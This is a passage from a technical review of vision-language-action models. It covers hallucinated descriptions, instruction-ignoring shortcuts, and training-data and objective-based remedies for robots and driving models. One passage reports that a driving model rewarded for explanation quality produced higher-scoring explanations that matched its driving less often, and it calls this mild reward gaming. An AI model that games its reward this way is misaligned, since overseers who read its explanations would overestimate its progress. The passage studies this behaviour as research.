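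Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on four driving models that output trajectories. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, negated the decision in it, or substituted a decision from another scene. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

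effect of changed meaning = movement of the trajectory after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so a smaller effect could still matter on the road. But the pattern held across models that connect text to action in different ways. AutoVLA generates its action tokens directly after the text. The two Alpamayo models pass the language model's internal state to a separate action network. ORION's planner receives a planning vector and doesn't take the text as input.

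Manalu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with different kinds of information missing. The models could still plan well without reasoning or even images, but they planned worse without the background information supplied as text.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A command like "turn right" is a few words long and has usually just appeared in the reasoning, so the model can copy it. A trajectory is a list of positions that the text rarely specifies, so the model has to get them from somewhere else.

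Text can also control a robot arm when it determines the robot's goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the robot policy DeepThinkVLA a corrupted instruction, then replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the original instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Across 40 simulated tasks, most of the harm from corrupted reasoning occurred where language alone determined the goal. A false statement about which object to fetch is therefore probably more dangerous than one about something the camera can show.

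### False findings that carry forward

An error has little time to spread when a model sees one image and takes one action. Medical cases unfold over several turns, so a model can reuse something it made up earlier. In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked this using simulated consultations. They withheld test results, released them late or added contradictory facts, and had a judge model identify every claim that the available information didn't support.

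The table compares the ordinary cases with cases in which some evidence was missing and some arrived late. These cases included medical images.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-numerical claims without support | 13% → 17% | 14% → 20% | 5% → 12% |
| False claims that reappeared in later turns | 11% → 35% | 11% → 39% | 5% → 33% |
| Opportunities in which the model reasoned from a false claim | 6% → 20% | 11% → 34% | 5% → 20% |
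| Unsupported items in the final evidence | 8% → 9% | 13% → 13% | 3% → 7% |

Unsupported claims became somewhat more common, but the share that persisted more than tripled for every model. A test that checked only the first description would miss most of this change. The models also used some of their false claims as premises in later reasoning, which is the kind of dependence the argument assumes.

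But the increase was much smaller in the final conclusion, where the share of unsupported evidence hardly changed for two of the three models. A false finding can evidently persist for several turns without becoming one of the stated reasons for the diagnosis. It might still have influenced the diagnosis without being stated, which these measures wouldn't detect.

The percentages are rough because they come from only 15 original cases with images, and the same judge model decided what counted as false. In a separate check, the benchmark's automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings. Ding and colleagues tracked the false claims but didn't correct them, so they can't say how many diagnoses would have improved without the first false claim.

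### Which statements the decision needs

Even if a decision does depend on a description, most of what the description contains may be irrelevant. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, give the example of a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian near the crosswalk and another car parked on the shoulder. They sort such objects by what they do to the driver's choices:

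- The light is active, because removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- The pedestrian is dormant. They don't affect the car now, but could within half a second by stepping into the road.
- The parked car is a distractor, with no plausible way of affecting what the car is doing.

CHAIR counts a hallucinated pedestrian and a hallucinated parked car equally, so a method could improve its score by removing hallucinated parked cars without affecting the driving. It could also improve its score by describing less, but leaving out a real pedestrian is worse for a driver than adding a parked car that isn't there.

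Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about these relationships, and compared the driving models' trajectories with 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. When the prompt described a change to the scene, the driving models often changed their trajectories too much or not at all. Across models, question accuracy had no statistically detectable relationship with trajectory accuracy. With so few models, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the result doesn't support choosing a driving model by how well it answers questions.

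Lin and colleagues' car-park experiments suggest that relevance matters even when the text is accurate. They rewrote the training explanations to keep every relevant sign and arrow but cut irrelevant items from 4.2 per example to 0.3. Navigation F1 rose from 72.14 to 73.85. This gain is small and may not be due entirely to the shorter descriptions, because the rewritten explanations also connected the signs to the decision more clearly.

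Some errors are harmless because the machine can tolerate them. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared a language model, Llama-3, with a scripted planner in 75 matched pairs of simulated trials. Each planner had to make a robot arm pick up a block and put it in a marked area. The planners received the block's position as coordinates, not from a camera or image description. In 15 of the pairs, Joy deliberately gave both planners an old position that was 2.5 cm too high. Both succeeded every time because the gripper opened wide enough to compensate.

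Overall, the scripted planner succeeded in 64% of trials and the language model in 44%. The difference came entirely from 15 pairs in which Joy corrupted the language model's output format, causing the software to reject all 15 plans. The scripted planner didn't use that format, so the fault didn't affect it.

In the other 60 pairs, both planners succeeded in 33 and both failed in 27. In those 27, the block slipped out of the gripper or a fault sent the arm to the wrong place, which a better description of the table wouldn't have prevented. This comparison is useful for separating planning errors from execution failures, but it is weak evidence of how often either occurs, because Joy chose the faults. The task was also so simple that a language model had little opportunity to plan badly.

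### Where the argument works

The second premise is true by design in one case, where the planner receives a written description but no image. Suppose a vision-language model lists the objects in a kitchen for such a planner and wrongly includes a dishwasher. The planner can't check the list against an image, so it may well send the robot to load the dishwasher. Correcting the list removes the cause of the bad plan. Defenders of caption-based methods can reasonably argue that many real systems have a written description somewhere between the camera and the action.

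A more accurate description may improve decisions less than the caption score suggests. In a hypothetical example, a model hallucinates an object in 20 of 100 kitchens, and the object affects the task in 4 of them. A method that removes half of these hallucinations at random would halve the hallucination rate but prevent only about two bad plans per 100 tasks. If it also made the model leave out real objects, it could easily cause more bad plans than it prevented.

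So the argument is strongest when a model advises a separate planner that can't check the advice. It is weaker when the planner has its own map or sensors, though a false report can still cause trouble, as phantom braking shows.

When the model writes the plan itself, the argument only partly holds. The plan may draw on an earlier description, but it also draws on the image, the instruction and tendencies the model learned in training. In the HEAL experiments, even a correct list of objects didn't prevent bad plans, so a developer would need to measure the plans as well as the descriptions.

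A better caption score is little reason to expect a vision-language-action model (VLA) to drive or grip better. Many VLAs write no description, and in those that do, the trajectory seems to depend on it only weakly. Training that rewards agreement between reasoning and action might strengthen this dependence. Without evidence that a particular model's actions depend on its descriptions, a method for reducing hallucination needs a closed-loop test on the task itself.

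## Changing the training data

A policy trained on demonstrations can often copy the operator while ignoring the instruction, because the image usually reveals the task. The demonstrations also rarely include refusals, so the policy never learns what to do when the instruction names an object that isn't there, such as a dishwasher. Both problems come from the data, so different data might fix them.

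### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

Suppose a dataset contains thousands of images of a closed drawer, almost all paired with the instruction "open the drawer". A policy can learn to pull the handle whenever it sees a closed drawer, and it will do well in training without using the instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on what a policy loses by taking this visual shortcut.

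Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty as the average of −log p. The lowest loss a policy can reach using both inputs is H(a | v, ℓ), the uncertainty about the action that remains given the image and the instruction. Without the instruction, the lowest loss is H(a | v). The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action:

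H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v)

This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action adds about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because H(ℓ | v, a) can't be negative. If the image nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is at most some small ε, and a policy that ignores the instruction loses at most ε.

For example, take one kitchen scene with a drawer and a cupboard. In 99 of 100 demonstrations the instruction is "open the drawer", and in the other it is "open the cupboard". Using base-2 logarithms, which give the answer in bits:

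H(ℓ | v) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

If each instruction has exactly one right action, a policy that reads the instruction can reach a loss of zero. A policy that ignores it does best by giving the drawer a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of 0.08 bits. It would almost always open the drawer when asked to open the cupboard, but cupboard requests are too rare to raise the loss much.

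With a 50:50 split, the calculation becomes:

H(ℓ | v) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

Ignoring the instruction now costs about twelve times as much, and the policy can't do better than a coin toss.

Balancing the tasks helps less than this suggests, because each demonstration pairs hundreds of images with a single instruction. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer, the image alone shows which task it is. If the task is uncertain only in the first 10 of 200 frames, with 1 bit of uncertainty in each, the average is 1 × 10/200 = 0.05 bits per frame, even with perfectly balanced tasks.

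The derivation shows that a network would lose little by taking the shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the network will do so. Xu and colleagues argue that training favors the image-only policy because it is simpler. That seems plausible and fits the small gap that *LangForce* found between robots trained with and without instructions.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested for the shortcut more directly in *LA4VLA*. They trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on short movements, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". Then they kept the instruction fixed and changed the image, with 100 cases per condition. With the usual image, 98% of the movements went in the instructed direction. With no image, 63% did, although a missing image is unfamiliar input and might confuse any policy. Images from demonstrations of the opposite movement gave stronger evidence, because only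 35% of the movements then followed the instruction, fewer than the 50% expected by chance.

The same algebra works with the image and the text swapped. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) shows that a question-answering model loses only I(answer; image | question) if it ignores the image. This loss can be small because many answers can be guessed from the question alone. For 46.1% of questions across the ten domains studied, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

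### Adding instructions the robot could have followed

One remedy is to give the same image several instructions that call for different actions, which raises H(ℓ | v). Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, do this without recording anything new. For a wheeled robot, their method works as follows:

1. A program splits each recorded drive at its sharp turns and labels the pieces with simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
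2. The recordings have no instructions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro writes some that describe what the robot did.
3. At each split, Gemini proposes something else the robot could have done, along with a matching simple command. If the robot turned right toward a hallway, the alternative might be to go to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
4. A smaller policy, which follows only simple commands, generates the next eight steps of movement for the alternative.
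5. The VLA trains on both the original drives and the alternative endings.

The smaller policy has less opportunity to take the shortcut because a command like "turn left" narrows the possible movements whatever the image shows. After filtering, the navigation dataset had 16,000 drives and 86,000 alternative movements. For a robot arm, a similar process generated 500,000 alternative instructions and actions from 60,000 demonstrations.

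Glossop and colleagues compared the resulting models with otherwise identical ones trained without the alternatives. They tested navigation on 27 tasks in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five attempts per task. The task-by-task results add up to 68 successes in 135 attempts (50%) with the alternatives and 23 (17%) without them. This gain of 33 percentage points is somewhat more than the 27% they report. When told to move to a metal dishwasher, the robot succeeded in three of five attempts with the alternatives and one of five without them.

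But the CAST model did worse than the standard model on some tasks. On two instructions, to move to the left or the right of a pillar, it succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts, while the standard model succeeded in all 10.

The arm results fit the shortcut explanation fairly well. The team ran six tasks ten times each, first with only the relevant objects on the table and then with distractors. Without distractors, a model can infer the task from the image, and the two models did about equally well (35 successes with the added data and 32 without). With distractors, the task results add up to 32 successes with the added data and 19 without, although the paper prints the first total as 35.

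| Instruction, with distractors present | With CAST data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mushroom | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Reach for the carrot | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Pick up the frog | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 4/10 | 8/10 |

The standard model's results in the last three rows are what one would expect if it favored the plate regardless of the instruction. Glossop and colleagues say it often wavers between the options. The CAST model did better across those three rows combined, but worse on the plate. With no distractors, it put the mushroom in the pot in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 for the standard model. Ten attempts are too few to say much about any single task, but the added data may have made the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

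The labels also contain many errors. Eleven people checked 440 navigation labels and judged about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives correct. Gemini was usually right about the objects and mostly made mistakes about how the robot moved relative to them. For example, it described a robot as following a path to a building when the robot had left the path. Some alternative endings would probably have caused a collision. Robots trained on these labels still improved, even though the labelling model was hallucinating. A plausible explanation is that the policy learns even from noisy labels that different instructions require different movements.

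CAST also generates no new images, so the model never trains on what the robot would see after taking the alternative turn. This may partly explain why the robot recovered badly from interruptions. On six hallway tasks, its success rate fell when a person walked in front of it, from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night. The robot often avoided the person but then failed to return to the task.

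### Adding instructions the robot cannot follow

CAST's alternatives are all meant to be feasible, so they can teach a robot to open the cupboard instead of the drawer, but not what to do when there is no cupboard.

Researchers had already seen a version of this problem in image description. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that the answer to most yes/no questions in the training data was "yes". Models trained on this data tended to agree with misleading questions and even explain their answers. LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset, added negative instructions about objects that weren't in the image.

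Newer work suggests that the type of negative example matters. LRV-Instruction's negative examples changed the instruction, whereas Ahmed and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the image. They paired each training question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. The model had to answer when shown the right image and decline otherwise. Together with an earlier training stage that used a different loss, this reduced the share of invalid images for which models answered as if they had the right evidence from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. General refusal training did not have this effect.

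But the models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was fine. When one model was trained with four different random seeds, this happened on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the seed. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one, such as a different X-ray. These results all concern questions about images, so they don't show that a robot trained this way would stop.

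Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, applied the idea to a robot arm. Their model, IVA, first writes whether it can carry out the instruction. If it can't, it explains the problem or suggests an alternative. The training data came from nine simulated tasks with 800 episodes each, and paired true instructions with false-premise ones. Some false premises were plausible, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers, and others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant". According to IVA's project page, the team inserted false premises at 10% of the steps. About 65% of episodes had plausible ones, 20% had absurd ones, and the rest had none.

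IVA detected all the plausible false premises and 97.78% of the absurd ones. The published paper reports a 58.89% improvement in detection over the baselines and a 27.89% increase in successful responses to false premises. Performance on valid tasks didn't suffer noticeably. IVA succeeded on 42.67% of them and the baseline, LLaRVA, on 38.67%, with error margins of more than 8 points on each figure.

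The near-perfect detection rate probably overstates how well IVA would do in a home, because the test used the same nine tasks and the same two types of false instruction as the training data. The evaluation also ran the predicted movement only when the written reply accepted the instruction, so a real robot would need software to enforce the same rule. Otherwise the arm might keep going, as the arms in Hou and colleagues' experiments often did.

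A camera facing a small table can see most of what matters, but a robot told to fetch a plate from the kitchen can't tell from the doorway whether there is one, so it has to search before it reports a problem. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this situation, built from scans of real buildings. A language model rewrites each instruction to name a plausible object that isn't on the list for the target room. An object detector then checks every view of the room, and if it finds the object, the language model chooses another. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of them, but the team kept only 45% of the original episodes after filtering out those it couldn't verify or use.

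Su and colleagues added a "not found" action to DUET, an existing navigation model, and trained it on these examples. They found that such a model tends to stop too early. Ordinary navigation has a clear place to stop, but in a search many routes are reasonable, and nothing in the recorded path marks when the robot has seen enough. A model that copies the path can therefore learn to choose "not found" without learning to search first.

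In ROAM, the proposed remedy, a trained navigator takes the robot to the right room, and a language model then directs the search using image captions, an object detector and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. The model reports "found" if the detector is confident enough, and "not found" only after it has gathered enough evidence or run out of places or time to search.

To discourage early stopping, the main score, REV-SPL, gives nothing unless the robot reaches the right room and makes the right decision. If it does both, the score is:

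share of the room's objects seen × (shorter of actual and reference search ÷ longer of the two)

A robot that makes the right decision after seeing 80% of the objects, but searches only half the reference distance, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table shows results in buildings that were not in the training data. Half of the instructions were feasible.

| Measure | DUET with "not found" | ROAM with GPT-3.5 | ROAM with GPT-4o |
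|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the right room | 53.8% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Right room and right decision | 33.8% | 37.6% | 41.4% |
| Share of objects seen | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| REV-SPL | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.6% |

The paper describes the rise from 4.2% to 6.1% as a 45% improvement, which is correct but makes a small gain sound large. ROAM searches more thoroughly than DUET, but its decisions are only slightly better. In episodes where the robot reached the right room, DUET decided correctly about 63% of the time and ROAM 64%, or 66% with GPT-4o. Always giving the same answer would score roughly 50%. The GPT-4o version also searched more than twice as far as the GPT-3.5 version, which is why its REV-SPL is lower.

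When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported that an object was missing, 55.7% of the errors came from failing to reach the right room and 31.0% from problems recognizing the object. More false-premise examples might help with recognition, but they wouldn't do much for a robot that hasn't reached the right room.

### Changing the order of the data

A third approach uses existing recordings but changes what the model trains on first. APT begins by training the action head, the part of the network that produces movements, without any instructions. In this first stage, the vision-language model stays fixed and the action head learns which movements are likely given the image. In the second stage, APT adds layers that bring in the instruction and trains the action head again on the full data.

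In either order, the instruction can still reduce the loss by at most ε. But after the first stage, the action head has learned much of what the image can predict, so the instruction accounts for a larger share of the remaining loss. Xu and colleagues also argue that an untrained action head sends poor training signals back into the vision-language model, which damages its language understanding.

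They tested this on simulated pick-and-place tasks, with success rates in percent shown below. The models in the first two rows use the same architecture, and π0.5 is a widely used VLA.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT architecture, one stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| APT architecture, two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
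| π0.5 | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |

The gains are largest where the robot can't rely on a familiar scene. On the part of LIBERO-PRO where the instruction names a different object from the one in training, APT's success rate averaged about 28% across the four groups of tasks, compared with 21% for LangForce, which changes the training objective, and under 1% for π0.5. APT did worse than π0.5 on one group in which the objects had swapped places, partly because it hit obstacles. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, APT nearly matched π0.5, with 96.1% against 96.9%.

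On a real robot arm, APT picked up unseen objects in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5. The difference was clearest when one instruction contained two tasks. π0.5 usually continued with the first task and tried to put everything in the storage box, while APT mostly moved on to the second.

LA4VLA instead removes images from the first stage of training. Lin and colleagues cut 9,560 recorded demonstrations into short movements, such as moving left or lowering an object, and give each its own instruction. The model first learns to produce these movements from the instruction and the robot's joint readings alone, so it cannot use images as a shortcut. It then trains on normal data with images, because it still needs vision to find objects.

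The comparison is fairly well controlled. One version trained on the same short movements with their images restored, another trained on the data first without images and then with them, and a third trained on a mix of both. All then had the same final training on the test tasks. MetaWorld and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks, and the figures are average success rates in percent.

| Pretraining data | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm |
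|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Without images, then with | 86.8 | 96.3 | Not reported |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

The real-arm results are the most relevant here because the starting scene was the same whatever the goal. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions or place a drink in one of nine squares, and it could tell which only from the instruction. Removing the images from pretraining raised success from 48.3% to 81.7%, although each figure is based on only 60 attempts. It is unclear whether the mixture or the sequence works better, since each scored highest on one of the simulated benchmarks.

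Lin and colleagues also repeated their direction test after pretraining without images, and 99% of the movements followed the instruction. But the test was also run without images, so it can't show whether the finished robot would resist a misleading image, which was the original problem.

The method needs no new recordings, but it needs a lot of human checking. A vision-language model proposed 56,899 clips of short movements with instructions. Reviewers rejected about 42%, mostly for faults such as wrong boundaries or instructions that didn't match the movement, which left 33,116. APT avoids this work because its first stage needs no labels beyond the recorded actions, though it adds a training stage of 100,000 steps.

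Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly. Oddly, both work even though one begins by hiding the instruction and the other by hiding the image. Perhaps both help because the model learns part of the task in a setting where the usual shortcut is unavailable or does no harm. Both also train on demonstrations of tasks the robot could do. A robot trained either way may be better at opening a cupboard when asked, but neither study tested what it does when there is no cupboard.

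## Changing the training objective

A new training objective changes how a model's outputs are scored during training, whereas new data changes the examples it learns from. A new objective can sometimes get more out of existing recordings.

Imitation training does little to penalize hallucinations, such as naming an absent object, more than harmless changes of wording. Suppose a demonstration reads "Open the drawer", and after "Open the" the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.6. The loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "cupboard", which is in the kitchen, or to "dishwasher", which isn't.

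During imitation, the model also continues only from the demonstrator's words, never its own, so it gets no practice recovering after writing "dishwasher". NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduces a driving model, gives both problems as reasons to go beyond imitation. A model that only imitates may cite causes that aren't in the scene, and it gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

### Preferring the grounded answer

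Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. Each pair has an image v, a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁺ | v, x)) − log(p(y⁻ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁻ | v, x))])

- p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy, which developers usually make before this training starts.
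- Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer.
- β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Take the kitchen without a dishwasher. The preferred plan reports the problem and asks where the knives should go, and the rejected plan starts by opening the dishwasher. At first both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose that training then moves them to +0.5 and −1.0. The grounded plan is now about 1.6 times as likely as before, and the dishwasher plan about 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1:

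loss = −log σ(0.1 × [0.5 − (−1.0)]) = −log σ(0.15) ≈ −log 0.537 ≈ 0.62

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1.0 and −2.5 would also give a loss of 0.62, although both plans would then be less likely than before. So DPO can teach a model to avoid the dishwasher plan without making it more likely to ask about the knives.

The pairs often come from human annotators or a stronger model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, propose a method called APASI, in which the model makes its own rejected answers:

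1. The model describes an image. This is the preferred answer, even if it already contains some hallucinations.
2. A program counts which objects tend to appear together in the model's descriptions. Couches, for example, often appear with chairs.
3. The program selects about a fifth of the sentences for replacement. It favors later ones, where hallucinations are more common.
4. For each selected sentence, it picks an object that often accompanies the others but isn't in the description. The model then completes a sentence such as "There is a chair" without seeing the image.

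The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The POPE column gives F1 scores rather than accuracy, and MMBench is a general test of image understanding.

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | CHAIR | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before APASI | 51.0% | 13.7% | 85.9 | 62.3 |
| One round, about 23,000 examples | 38.1% | 9.2% | 85.6 | 66.7 |
| Three rounds, same images | 31.7% | 7.2% | 85.0 | 65.6 |
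| One round, about 130,000 examples | 23.2% | 5.1% | 85.0 | 67.2 |

The descriptions improved a lot, but the answers to yes/no questions got slightly worse. APASI seems to have changed what the model mentions in its descriptions more than its ability to recognize what is in an image. For a newer model, Qwen2-VL 7B, the share of descriptions with hallucinations also fell, from 44.4% to 23.8%.

The quality of the rejected answers matters. When Lu and colleagues inserted random objects into them instead of likely ones, 44.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still contained a hallucination. When they gave the model no object to write about, the figure rose to 66.7%, higher than before training. Replacing the preferred answers with reference descriptions made almost no difference.

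APASI checks that the inserted object is absent from the description, but not that it is absent from the image. Some rejected sentences are therefore probably true, and training on them could teach the model to leave out real objects. The main results don't include how many real objects the descriptions mention, so part of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects. The higher MMBench scores make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation.

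All these results concern descriptions and questions. Someone could insert a dishwasher into a written plan in the same way, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to apply DPO to pairs of robot trajectories. It also warns that feedback from physical attempts is expensive to collect, and that a robot exploring unsafe actions can do physical harm.

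### Making the action depend on the instruction

*LangForce* uses a new objective to discourage the visual shortcut. Its pilot compared training with and without instructions on several simulated tests. The table gives success rates in percent, with the finished method in the last column.

| Simulated test | No instructions | Ordinary training | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 | 52.6 |
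| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 | 95.2 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 | 99.4 |
| SimplerEnv, unfamiliar-looking scenes | near 0 | 55.2 | 66.5 |

In LIBERO Goal, one scene can go with several tasks, so the robot needs the instruction, while in the other three LIBERO tests the scene reveals the task. The pilot therefore shows a serious flaw in the tests: a robot can pass many of them without instructions. It doesn't show that ordinary models always ignore instructions, because a model that did could hardly score 97.4% on LIBERO Goal.

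The method starts from Bayes' rule, where a is the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first term, p(a | v), is how common the action is in scenes like this one. The fraction measures how much the action reveals about the instruction. If the image already gives the instruction away, the fraction is close to 1 and the policy is almost the same as p(a | v). LangForce adds a reward for the logarithm of the fraction:

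R = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

In the earlier kitchen example, 99 of 100 demonstrations open the drawer and one opens the cupboard. If the instruction can be inferred with certainty from the arm's movement, R is log 1 − log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 for "open the cupboard" but only log 1 − log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for "open the drawer". The rare request therefore accounts for most of the reward, though it has almost no effect on imitation training.

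To estimate these quantities, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens that collect information for the action head. A token in this kind of language model can draw only on the tokens before it, so their position determines what they contain. In one pass, the order is image, learned tokens, instruction, and the action head must predict the movement from the image alone. In the other, the learned tokens come last and contain information from both the image and the instruction. The total loss is:

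loss = 0.7 × (action loss with the instruction) + 0.3 × (action loss without it) − 0.1 × R

The robot runs only the pass with the instruction, so the method doesn't slow it down. Training holds log p(ℓ | v) fixed when computing R, because otherwise the model could increase R by getting worse at predicting instructions from images.

The implementation doesn't quite match the derivation. LangForce estimates p(ℓ | a, v) from the image-only pass, where the learned tokens have access to neither the instruction nor the demonstrated action. In principle, they can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. The experiments therefore support the method better than the derivation does.

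On SimplerEnv, the learned tokens alone raised success from 55.2% to 57.5%. Training with both passes but without the reward R raised it to 61.3%, and adding R raised it to 66.5%, so R accounted for less than half of the total gain. Tripling R's weight lowered success to 61.6%.

Some of the RoboCasa gain may also have little to do with language. On six tasks that involve putting something into a container and closing it, the model without instructions averaged 54.0%, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary model and 55.7% for LangForce. Language seems to have mattered more on a task with a placemat and a bowl, where the model without instructions scored 32%, the ordinary model 44% and LangForce 62%.

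The tests on a real robot arm give clearer evidence. With four vegetables, LangForce picked up and placed the right one in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. With a block of an unfamiliar color, its success rate was still low, at 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the ordinary model.

These are all results from actions, but every instruction was one the robot could carry out.

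### Rewarding agreement between reasons and actions

Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself produces, so it can penalize a false reason or a bad movement directly. Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation and then a trajectory for the next six seconds. After imitation training, NVIDIA sampled several outputs for each scene and compared each one's reward, r, with the average for its group:

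advantage = r − average reward in the group

Training makes outputs with a high advantage more likely. The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning:** A large reasoning model looks at the camera images and a reference explanation, then scores the new explanation from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement:** A program converts the trajectory into simple moves, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behavior in the explanation. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
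- **Trajectory:** The model loses reward for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

The table shows results for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters, which NVIDIA tested on recorded driving. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning score | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
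| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With only the reasoning reward, the model's explanations scored much better but matched its driving less often. Close encounters became less common, but anyone who read only the explanations would have overestimated the progress. This is a mild form of reward gaming, in which a model improves on what the reward measures without a similar improvement in the task.

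The reasoning scores come from the same kind of critic that supplied the reward, so an increase was likely. The path error is more independent evidence that the agreement reward helps. Neither reward in the third row directly measures distance from the human path, yet the error fell from 2.19 to 1.92 meters. Presumably, the car ends up closer to the right path when the explanation describes the right decision and the trajectory matches the explanation.

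The agreement reward alone doesn't ensure grounding. If the model reports a nonexistent pedestrian and brakes for it, the reward is 1, and only the reasoning critic can catch the error. But the reward does discourage vague explanations. If an explanation contains only general advice to be careful, the program can't find a decision in it and gives 0.

Matching also doesn't prove that the explanation determines the trajectory, as Manalu and colleagues' tests of two Alpamayo models suggest.

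NVIDIA also ran a closed-loop test on 75 difficult simulated scenes. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a model that produced only trajectories. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. This test compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't, so it can't show how much the rewards contributed.

### Limiting unsafe actions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train a vision-language-action (VLA) model to complete tasks while keeping unsafe events below a limit:

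maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ b

J_r is the expected total reward for the task, J_c the expected total cost of unsafe events, and b the limit. In the simulated homes they use, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each violation, such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove. Training combines the two goals with an adjustable weight, λ:

loss = −J_r + λ × (J_c − b)

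λ rises when the cost is above the limit b, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the cost is below it. Zhang and colleagues set b at 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
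| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

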